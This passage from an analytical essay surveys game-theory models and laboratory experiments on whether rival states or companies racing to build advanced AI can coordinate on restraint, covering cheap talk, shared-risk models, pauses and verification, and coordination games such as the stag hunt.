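If both say "Hawk", both hold back, because each has learned that the other is willing to. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", normal leaders hold back and very tough ones arm.

A normal leader who hears "Dove" knows that the rival is either normal or very tough. The chance that the rival is normal is 82 out of 91, or 90 per cent, which is high enough for every normal leader to trust the rival. Fear of the very tough leaders would have spread to the normal ones through the fairly tough, but the fairly tough have identified themselves by saying "Hawk".

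No leader would gain by switching from "Dove" to "Hawk" or from "Hawk" to "Dove". A normal leader who said "Hawk" would start an arms race with every other normal leader. A very tough leader wants an unarmed rival, and gets one 82 per cent of the time by saying "Dove" but only 9 per cent of the time by saying "Hawk". Fairly tough leaders have little objection to arming, and mainly fear being unarmed against an armed rival. Saying "Hawk" prevents this, because they then always make the same choice as their rival.

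In this example, talk raises the chance of mutual restraint from zero to 68 per cent. The chance would be 88 per cent if only one leader in a thousand always armed, and 96 per cent if only one in ten thousand did. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the probability of a race approaches zero as such leaders become rarer. But if 5 per cent of leaders always arm, as in the first cascade, their equations have no solution and this pattern of talk no longer works.

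Even when leaders who always arm are rare, the model doesn't guarantee that talk will succeed. Leaders can ignore each other's statements and race. A second equilibrium has the same three groups in different proportions, and in it both sides hold back only about half the time, however rare the leaders who always arm. In any equilibrium where talk works, some peaceful leaders trust a rival who then arms.

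Baliga and Sjöström find examples of each strategy in history. They see sincere dovishness in Britain's offer to Germany of a pause in battleship building before the First World War, but Germany refused. In 1935, Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, and later broke the agreement. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire before he concluded arms control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because a historian could fit almost any negotiation into one of the three groups afterwards.

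Talk can't help in a true prisoner's dilemma. It also can't fix a faulty warning system, because a sincere promise doesn't prevent a false alarm. Talk by someone other than the two leaders can even make things worse. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, add an extremist in country A who knows how hawkish A's leader is and wants that leader to be aggressive. When the leader is wavering, the extremist publicly provokes B, which frightens B and so pushes A's leader into aggression. Neither side can safely ignore the provocation, because each expects the other to react. Even the extremist's silence is alarming, since it may mean that A's leader needs no encouragement.

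### Going first

Restraint may need less trust if one side holds back first and the other can see that it has. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, if both sides choose at once, each must think the other is at least 50 per cent likely to hold back. If one side goes first, racing gets it only 1, because its rival will see this and race too. Holding back gets it 3 if the rival does the same and 0 if the rival races, so it needs to be only about 33 per cent confident that the rival will hold back too.

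*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) shows that going first can prevent a mutual race from being an equilibrium, as well as lower this threshold. If the first side trusts its rival enough, it would do better to show restraint than to race. But its restraint must be visible and hard to reverse. If the rival mistook restraint for racing 10 per cent of the time, the first side would need 37 per cent trust. If the chance of a mistake were above one in three, it would need more trust than if both sides chose at once. In a repeated version of the game, a side that doesn't know its rival has misread it may mistake the rival's reaction for aggression, and the two can then remain in conflict permanently.

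The possibility of a second round can also prevent a cascade. *Stag Hunt with unknown outside options* (2021) studies players whose private gains from defecting come from nearly uniform distributions. They cooperate with a probability close to 1 if they might play again, even if a second round is very unlikely. This is encouraging for rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other, but less so if winning the race would end the contest for good.

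### When both sides are unsure of the same danger

In the cascade, leaders are unsure about each other's private costs. Rivals may also be unsure about something that affects them both, such as how dangerous a technology is. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that even very small private doubts about such a shared factor can determine which equilibrium rivals reach.

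Morris and Shin (2000) work through an example in *Global Games* that can describe two companies. Racing always earns a company 0. Holding back earns it θ if its rival also holds back, and θ − 1 if the rival races, so its required trust is 1 − θ. Whatever the rival does, holding back is best if θ is above 1, and racing is best if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt.

Neither company knows θ exactly. Each runs its own tests and gets an estimate with a typical error of, say, 0.01. If both estimates are about 0.3, the companies race even though both are practically certain that they would do better by holding back together.

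A company whose estimate is just above 0 would hold back only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. But its rival's estimate is nearly as likely to be below 0 as above it, and a rival with an estimate below 0 will race, so the company races too. Each company can work out that the other will race at such estimates, which makes racing best for any estimate up to about 0.03, then up to about 0.05, and so on up to 0.5. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, where holding back is clearly best, and also ends at 0.5.

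A company whose estimate is exactly 0.5 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it has exactly the 50 per cent trust it needs. Companies with higher estimates hold back and those with lower ones race. More precise tests don't move this dividing line, so restraint survives only if the required trust is below one half. Game theorists call a choice "risk dominant" if it is best against a rival who is equally likely to hold back or race.

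Private doubt about the harm raises the thresholds for restraint. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a harm of 3 requires 53 per cent trust, so private doubt would rule out restraint that looked possible when both countries knew the harm exactly. The harm would have to exceed 3.2, twice the 1.6 that turns the game into a stag hunt. In the build-or-not model, the chance of disaster would have to be above 18 per cent rather than 10. Even then a race would remain possible, because holding back is never the best response to a rival who races in these models, so the half of the argument that favours restraint has no case to start from.

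Larger groups may face a stricter test. Morris and Shin show that in a simple game with many players, each should act as if every possible share of the others were equally likely to hold back. A company with three rivals would then assign a 25 per cent chance each to none, one, two or all three holding back. If a single racer can cause the whole disaster, the company should hold back only if the chance it requires of all three doing the same is below 25 per cent. This is a rough guide, because *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* finds that with more players or more choices, such as several possible speeds, the outcome can depend on fine details of the errors.

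Acharya and Ramsay (2013) reach a bleaker result in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, where two countries are unsure whether military technology favours attack, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which would make it a stag hunt. If the required trust is above one half, neither country ever holds back, however strong its evidence for a stag hunt. Both can be certain that they are in a stag hunt, and that the other is certain too, and still race because of doubts at some higher layer of beliefs about each other's beliefs, as in the electronic mail game. At 75 per cent, for example, each further layer of confidence needs stronger evidence than the last, and no evidence is strong enough for all of them. Below one half, each further layer needs weaker evidence than the last, so restraint becomes possible.

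Talk is also less useful here. Acharya and Ramsay find that it never helps if only one country can speak and it has a fixed list of messages. If both can speak but each has only two messages, talk fails whenever the required trust is above 87.5 per cent. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders send different messages because they differ in how much they care about matching their rival. In Acharya and Ramsay's, a country with slightly worse evidence has the same reasons to sound peaceful as one with slightly better evidence, even though it then races. Acharya and Ramsay leave open whether richer conversations would work.

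A public test of the technology could help more than further private study. If both companies see the same result, neither has to wonder whether the other saw a slightly less alarming one. But as Morris and Shin (2007) note in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, public information can restore several equilibria. Restraint becomes possible even when the required trust is above one half, and a race becomes possible even when the required trust is below one half. Rivals who have common knowledge of the danger can therefore coordinate, but they still may not know which outcome to expect.

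How far these results apply depends on what rivals are unsure about. Baliga and Sjöström object that in van Damme and Carlsson's theory, each player becomes almost certain of the other's payoffs as the errors shrink, which they find implausible in many conflicts. The theory may fit disagreements over the results of AI safety tests fairly well, but doubts about another government's ambitions look more like the cascade.

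### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Knowing how dangerous a technology is differs from knowing how close a rival is to building it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of enmity, knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous even when nobody learns anything new about the danger itself. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

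| Enmity and highest possible capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. In the first row, the winner takes less than half of the possible precautions only if both teams' capabilities are in the bottom half of the range, which happens 25 per cent of the time. If both capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners when its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. In 44 per cent of cases, the gap is small enough that the winner takes less than half of the possible precautions.

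The second row shows that public knowledge isn't always worse. In that case, skill matters less relative to cutting corners, so even the strongest team takes only a third of all possible precautions if it can't see its rival. If it can see that the rival is far behind, it can take more.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck. They add a measure of decisiveness, m, which determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 88 per cent when m is 20.

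In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous above that. States compete less when public information shows that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners to win when it shows that they are close. Cutting corners is tempting only if a small lead is likely to decide the race. According to the summary of an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information holds only when decisiveness is high.

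In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a race is never more dangerous when rivals don't know their own capabilities than when each privately knows its own, but rivals can hardly choose to stay ignorant. They have more control over what they reveal to each other, and the model suggests that openness is most useful early on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a small lead mattered. Once scientists had narrowed the range, the race became more decisive, and according to the model, knowing that a rival was close would have become more dangerous.

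Emery-Xu and colleagues also illustrate their findings with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the Americans had learned that the Soviets had only four intercontinental missiles to their own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its capabilities. But fear of being behind cannot fully explain the race, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 and so built most of them after learning that it was ahead.

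Better information about weapons can also provoke an attack. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country facing a major power that may be either greedy or fearful. A greedy power attacks if it thinks the country is probably unarmed, and a fearful one attacks if it thinks the country is probably armed. Suppose the greedy power attacks when it puts the chance that the country is armed below 30 per cent, and the fearful one when it puts the chance above 60 per cent. A country that keeps the power's estimate between those figures and refuses inspections is safe from both types. If inspectors revealed whether the country was armed, one type or the other would attack.

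Rivals who want verification therefore need to decide what inspectors should report. Evidence that each side is taking precautions can build the trust that restraint requires, but details of how advanced each side's technology is may show them that the race is close enough to be worth trying to win.

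## Does a shared danger still restrain rivals once the race is under way?

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once, without seeing what its rival does, but companies already in a race choose repeatedly. One of them may have a system ready to deploy, or may fear that its rival has, and a company that slows down this month can speed up again the next. In one recent model of a race in progress, greater danger doesn't delay deployment at all. In another, a great enough danger makes profit-seeking firms slow down without any agreement.

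### How the danger can cancel out

David Tan, a finance researcher, released *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. In his model, two states can each deploy AGI at any moment, and the first deployment ends the game. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a deployment cost I. With probability p, deployment causes a disaster and each side loses D. Otherwise the technology is worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

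A state deciding whether to deploy compares two payoffs:

- Leading: (1 − p)(1 − S)V − pD − I
- Following: (1 − p)SV − pD

The expected harm from a disaster, pD, is the same in both payoffs, because a disaster strikes both sides whoever deployed. Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the point where a state is indifferent. The pD terms cancel, leaving V = I/((1 − p)(1 − 2S)). Each state deploys once the technology's value, V, reaches that level, however terrible a disaster would be.

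Suppose deploying costs 4, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, the follower gets nothing and the technology is currently worth 8.

| Harm from a disaster | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | A state deploys once V reaches | Deploying pays on average once V reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | −1.6 | −4 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | −17.6 | −20 | 5 | 30 |

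If the harm is 20, a state expects to lose 1.6 by deploying, but it deploys anyway because it would lose 4 if its rival went first. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 5 to 10, and a harm of 100 extends it to 30. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that these firms also race at an expected loss when the market is large enough.

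Tan contrasts racing to build AGI with launching a nuclear first strike. A state that doesn't strike can expect the peace to continue, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against striking. He assumes that a state that waits in the AGI race will still suffer any disaster its rival causes.

That comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each. If the harm is 20, waiting is better than deploying for a state that thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to wait too. If the harm is 100, the threshold falls to 12 per cent. The danger matters again, as it did in the one-shot models, and the suicide region is a stag hunt. A greater danger widens both the range in which rivals might race at a loss and the range in which they could both hold back.

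Tan replies that models like Abraham and colleagues' describe the choice before a race begins, and that once it has begun, the rival accelerates by default. An example supports this view. Suppose the harm is 20 and the technology becomes steadily more valuable. Both states expect somebody to deploy when its value reaches 10, because deploying then no longer carries an expected loss. Each would rather deploy at 9.9 and lose 0.08 than come second and lose 4. Knowing this, each would rather deploy at 9.8, and so on down to 5, where deploying first loses as much as coming second.

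This reasoning, like that of the centipede game, works only if each side is sure that the other will follow every step of it. It also requires that the expected benefit of deploying eventually exceed the expected harm. That would never happen if the chance of disaster stayed at 20 per cent, the harm from a disaster were 100, and the technology could never be worth more than 20. In Tan's model it does happen, because safety research keeps reducing the chance of disaster.

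Tan concludes that "warning shots", limited disasters that alarm everyone, would slow the race only if governments responded by changing the payoffs. Warning shots would raise each side's estimate of D, the harm from a disaster, but D cancels out. They might even speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 30 per cent chance, it deploys at a value of 2.5 when the harm is 20. When the harm is 100, it deploys at any value, to keep its rival from going first.

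Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a penalty that only the deployer pays, which doesn't cancel out. To deter every deployment that would leave the two states worse off overall, the penalty would have to be twice the harm a disaster does to each. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral against a global catastrophe. The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received a third of it, states in the example with a harm of 20 would wait until the technology was worth 15, and the suicide region would disappear. With a harm of 100, the share would have to be about 45 per cent. Whoever set the share would need to know how great the danger was, because the racers still wouldn't respond to it.

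### When firms can change speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and can resume after pausing. No single deployment ends the race. The state of the race is described by each firm's capability and a safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. The threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than the firms' full speed.

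There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate that may rise with the distance above the threshold. If development pauses there, the danger therefore lasts until the threshold rises to that firm's level.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with a pacing strategy:

- Two firms that are level with each other and at the threshold advance at speed g, so they are never in danger.
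- If they are below the threshold, they race up to it.
- If they are a little above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would cost too much.
- A firm that has fallen behind its rival races to catch up. The leader chooses its best response, which may be to slow down at once, to race a little further first or never to slow down.

Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent. The threshold rises at half that speed, and the disaster rate is the same at any distance above the threshold.

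| Disaster rate above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

The 5 per cent cutoff comes from comparing a mutual race with mutual pacing. Profits grow by about 10 per cent a year if both firms race and 5 per cent if both pace. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, which isn't worth an annual risk of more than 5 per cent of losing everything. The general formula for the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), where α is the growth a firm gets from its own progress at full speed and β is the growth it loses to its rival's progress at full speed.

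The 10 per cent cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival will never slow down. While the leader is ahead, it alone determines whether anybody is above the threshold. By pacing, it gives up half of the 20 per cent growth from its own progress but avoids the danger until its rival catches up. If the disaster rate is above 10 per cent, pacing is worthwhile even though the rival keeps racing, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. In the one-shot models of a shared catastrophe, a mutual race remained an equilibrium at any level of danger, because a side that held back alone was no safer.

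Between the cutoffs, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the threshold and its rival is slightly behind. Racing is worth 0.345 times the leader's current profits. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 times those profits if the rival then keeps racing. If the rival then paces too, the same formulas give about 0.370.

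Even a high disaster rate doesn't guarantee safety. Firms that start too far above the threshold still race under the pacing strategy, so pacing may fail if it begins when capabilities are already well ahead of safety. The model also assumes that both firms know the threshold, the disaster rate and each other's profits exactly.

Safety research can support or undermine restraint in this model. If it made the threshold rise at 80 per cent of full speed, firms that keep pace with safety would give up less growth, and the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. But if it cut the disaster rate above the threshold from 6 to 4 per cent in the original example, pacing would stop being an equilibrium, so a safety advance can end restraint here too.

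### Why the models disagree

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if one side holds back | Its rival deploys | Its rival may hold back too |
| What the loser gets | Little or nothing | Profits that shrink as it falls further behind |
| Whether a side can change course | No, the first deployment is final | Yes, firms can pause and resume |
| Whether waiting reduces the danger | Not for a side whose rival deploys at once | Yes, as the safety threshold catches up |

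The assumption about the rival matters most. In the example with a harm of 20, allowing some chance that the rival would wait made the danger matter again, even though no other assumption changed. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also race if they are certain that their rival will always race, unless the disaster rate is above the upper cutoff.

The loser's share affects when states deploy, but it can't explain the cancellation, because pD drops out whatever the share is. The share also affects how much a short burst of speed is worth. In the example with two firms, a firm that raced for six months while its rival paced would end up with about 8 per cent more profit than its rival, whereas in Tan's race it might win everything.

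Rivals' ability to respond to each other's restraint matters more than their ability to resume racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can never restart once they have stopped, in a world where the danger disappears once both have stopped. Past a certain point, each firm would rather stop than continue alone. A firm that reaches this point can therefore stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If each firm can see the other's decision immediately and both are known to be rational, neither goes further. In Tan's model, states never get the chance to respond to each other's restraint.

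The two accounts may describe different stages of the same race. AI companies have so far released a series of models, and rivals have had time to respond to each one, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan's account would fit a final stage in which one system could decide the race. He argues that reliable monitoring would calm the race as long as it showed that the rival was far from being able to deploy. Once it showed that the rival was close, a side that was behind might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

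### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies usually know how good their rivals' released models are, but not what those rivals are using internally. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

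Fudenberg and Koh add such a lag to their model. Each firm paces until it sees that its rival has not, and then races forever. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead throughout the lag. Once its rival finds out, the rival races too, but at equal speeds it can't close the gap, so the firm that sped up first earns higher profits until the disaster happens.

The lag matters when the danger is between the two cutoffs, where the longest lag that pacing can survive increases with the danger. If firms in the earlier example discount future profits by 15 per cent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest lag of about one year when the disaster rate is 5.5 per cent and about six years when it is 7.5 per cent. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with a very short lag. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag, because each firm would pace regardless of what it thought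 its rival was doing.

The six-week lag is well under the one-year limit, but profits in the example grow slowly. If growth, discounting and danger were all ten times as fast, the limit would shrink to about five weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside them and track unreleased models.

Faster detection isn't always better, however. *Racing to Ruin* considers firms that aren't sure whether their rival would ever stop. If a firm learns of its rival's decision quickly, it can stop first more safely, since a willing rival will soon follow. But it also loses less by continuing until the rival has proved that it has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

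In the paper's main example, with time measured in years, a race would bring disaster after one year on average. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the firms can still stop together at an agreed moment. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than seven months, stopping is possible again. This pattern appears only within a narrow range of trust, between about 7 and 12 per cent in the example, and it assumes that a firm can't restart. It is a reason to make monitoring fast enough that firms dare to stop first, rather than to avoid monitoring.

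### What would a pause achieve?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) simulates pauses in a race between two countries, one six months behind the other. The simulation starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. In the simulation, using powerful models and training stronger ones are both dangerous, but safety research reduces both dangers. Several of the inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations rather than estimates.

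| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% |

The leader can pause alone for 12 months without losing its lead, even though it is only six months ahead. At the start, about four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it runs out of these as it catches up. A 12-month mutual pause is only 2 percentage points safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone. Its main advantage is that it can last longer, because neither country gains on the other.

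A pause helps mostly because researchers can use the time to work on safety. If the leader spends the 12 months serving customers instead of doing safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 71 per cent. Slowing down at the wrong time can make things worse. A cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the total risk from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and allows the follower to catch up.

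These results depend heavily on assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to protect everyone. If the follower keeps developing its AI instead, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent when both race, 94 per cent when the leader pauses for 12 months and 79 per cent when both pause for 24 months. One reason is that Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If it learned equally fast, the 94 per cent figure would fall to 62 per cent. A temporary pause may therefore achieve little unless the rivals also agree on how development will continue afterwards.

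### How long could verification work?

During a pause, the countries' AI stops improving but they keep adding computing power, so a country that secretly resumed development would progress faster the longer the pause had lasted. In Gan's simulation, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. Inspectors would have less time to catch a later cheater, even though the gap between the two countries' AI hadn't changed.

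Gan uses a simple game to work out how long an agreement could last. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond, and 1 from a race. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts and the cheating country gets 1. A country then gains nothing by cheating if inspectors have at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A 32 per cent chance is enough to deter a country that calculates this way, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three.

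The less time inspectors have, the harder they have to work to keep the same chance of success. Eventually the burden of inspections outweighs what the countries gain by pausing.

| Assumptions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It can't begin |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
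| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, which is much longer than any of these. Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At the costs in the main example, the two could not begin an agreement, but they could if inspections cost half as much.

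The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in the simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated from the start would still finish first. If finishing first is what counts, the follower has less reason to cheat than the game implies.

The game assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race and 10 per cent after a mutual pause. Gan also tries the simulation's figures, 80 per cent and 2 per cent, and finds that a danger this great can undermine the agreement. If the follower cheated early, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so even perfect inspections wouldn't deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable,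 and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

When the danger is much smaller, with a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, the threat is credible from the beginning. But the countries then gain so little by pausing that the agreement can last only a few days before the burden of inspections outweighs the benefit.

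## What happens when people face these choices in experiments?

Players in game theory do whatever serves them best and usually expect their rivals to do the same. Real people may cooperate or race when the theory predicts the opposite. Experimenters test these predictions by paying volunteers according to their choices in small games. They can change one thing at a time, such as what the players know or how much they could lose, which nobody can do with a real race.

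### Does it matter how people learn something?

Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014) asked participants to imagine being a baker who must decide whether to make hot dog buns. The buns are profitable only if a butcher makes hot dogs the same day, so the choice is a stag hunt. Participants learned the day's hot dog price in different ways.

| What the baker knows | Share who made buns |
|---|---|
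| The price, but not whether the butcher knows it | 10% to 15% |
| The price, and that a messenger has told the butcher too | About 50% |
| The price, which a loudspeaker has announced to everyone | About 85% |

The figures are approximate. Thomas gave them as 15, 50 and 85 per cent in remarks quoted on the blog New Savanna (2015), while the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives the lowest as about 10 per cent. The middle row combines two groups. Bakers in one of them also knew that the butcher knew they had heard the price, but they still cooperated much less often than bakers who heard it over the loudspeaker.

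Half of the bakers took the risk without common knowledge, so people can cooperate without it. But the difference between 50 and 85 per cent could decide whether countries race. In the earlier example of two countries developing AGI, with a shared harm of 3, each country needed 53 per cent trust in its rival before it would hold back. If its rival behaved like these bakers, a country would race after a private exchange of warnings and hold back after a public one.

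However, the loudspeaker announced an opportunity rather than a danger. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes the study as research on cooperation that benefits both people, and neither the butcher nor the baker could gain by getting ahead of the other. The experiment therefore can't show what an announcement would do in a prisoner's dilemma.

People are also fairly good at recognising when something is out in the open. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, had participants read stories about events such as a car crash. When two neighbours saw the crash together, 63 per cent of participants thought it justified to credit them with beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. When one neighbour had secretly learned that the other saw it, 23 per cent still thought so. A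 government that made the same mistake as this 23 per cent might hold back because it wrongly assumed its rival knew the danger was out in the open.

### Public and private information

A larger experiment found that common knowledge made much less difference. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested the theory that small private doubts can determine which equilibrium players reach. An earlier version of their paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions of 15 students each, held in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

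Students chose between a safe payment and a gamble for a prize of between 10 and 90 points. The gamble paid only if enough of the group also took it, and fewer people had to take it when the prize was bigger. Gambling corresponds to holding back in a race, and taking the safe payment corresponds to racing. In some sessions, everyone saw the exact size of the prize. In others, each student saw a private estimate that could be up to 10 points too high or too low.

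When the safe payment was 20, everybody gained by gambling together once the prize exceeded 20, but the theory predicts that students will gamble only when the prize reaches about 44. In most sessions, a prize of that size required nine gamblers. Students who all saw the prize started gambling between these two points. Those with private estimates stayed closer to the theory's prediction and earned less, but Heinemann and colleagues call the differences in behaviour small. They also describe an experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter that found no significant difference.

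The two sets of results are easier to reconcile once we see that "private" meant different things in each. A baker with private knowledge couldn't tell whether the butcher knew anything. The students in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment all knew that everyone had an estimate within 10 points of the truth, and they saw the results of 160 decisions. Publicity probably matters most when one side doubts whether its rival has noticed the danger, and less when both have been watching the same evidence for years.

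Groups with public information were at least as predictable as those with private information, even though common knowledge allows several equilibria in theory. A later experiment, Heinemann's *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (2024), used players with unequal payoffs, as the leader and laggard in a race would have. Morris and Shin's simple rule, which treats every share of cooperators as equally likely, predicted their choices better than the full theory did.

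### When everyone stands to lose

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game about shared danger. Students played in groups of six, and each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability that everyone knew in advance. They couldn't talk to each other.

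| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each student's payoff if all pay €20 | Expected payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The level of risk mattered, roughly as the models predict. With a 10 per cent risk, the students were better off keeping their money and accepting the risk, and no group reached the target. With a 90 per cent risk, all of them would have gained by paying their share, but half of the groups still narrowly failed. Those students knew the danger, knew that the others knew it, and had good reason to prevent it, but they had no way to agree on who would pay.

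### Why an uncertain threshold does so much harm

Communication can solve that problem when everyone knows exactly what they have to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, including its buyer. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost each member about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

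Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that they would need between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely.

| Chips needed | Loss in a catastrophe | Average pledge | Average purchase | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

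Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold was disastrous. The difference comes from how much one more chip is worth to the student who buys it. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the chip still saves far more than it costs. So a student who expects the others to do their part has good reason to do the same, as in a stag hunt.

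If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This is worth 15 cents to each member of the group, or 20 cents including the 5 cents that every chip pays them. The chip is therefore worth €2 to the group, but only 20 cents to the student who spends €1 on it. The uncertainty has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, where no student gains by buying these chips, but all would be better off if everyone bought every chip they could.

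In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible tipping points to see when cooperation would return. The same arithmetic determines how much a chip is worth to its buyer.

| Chips needed | Value of one more chip in the range to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |
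| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
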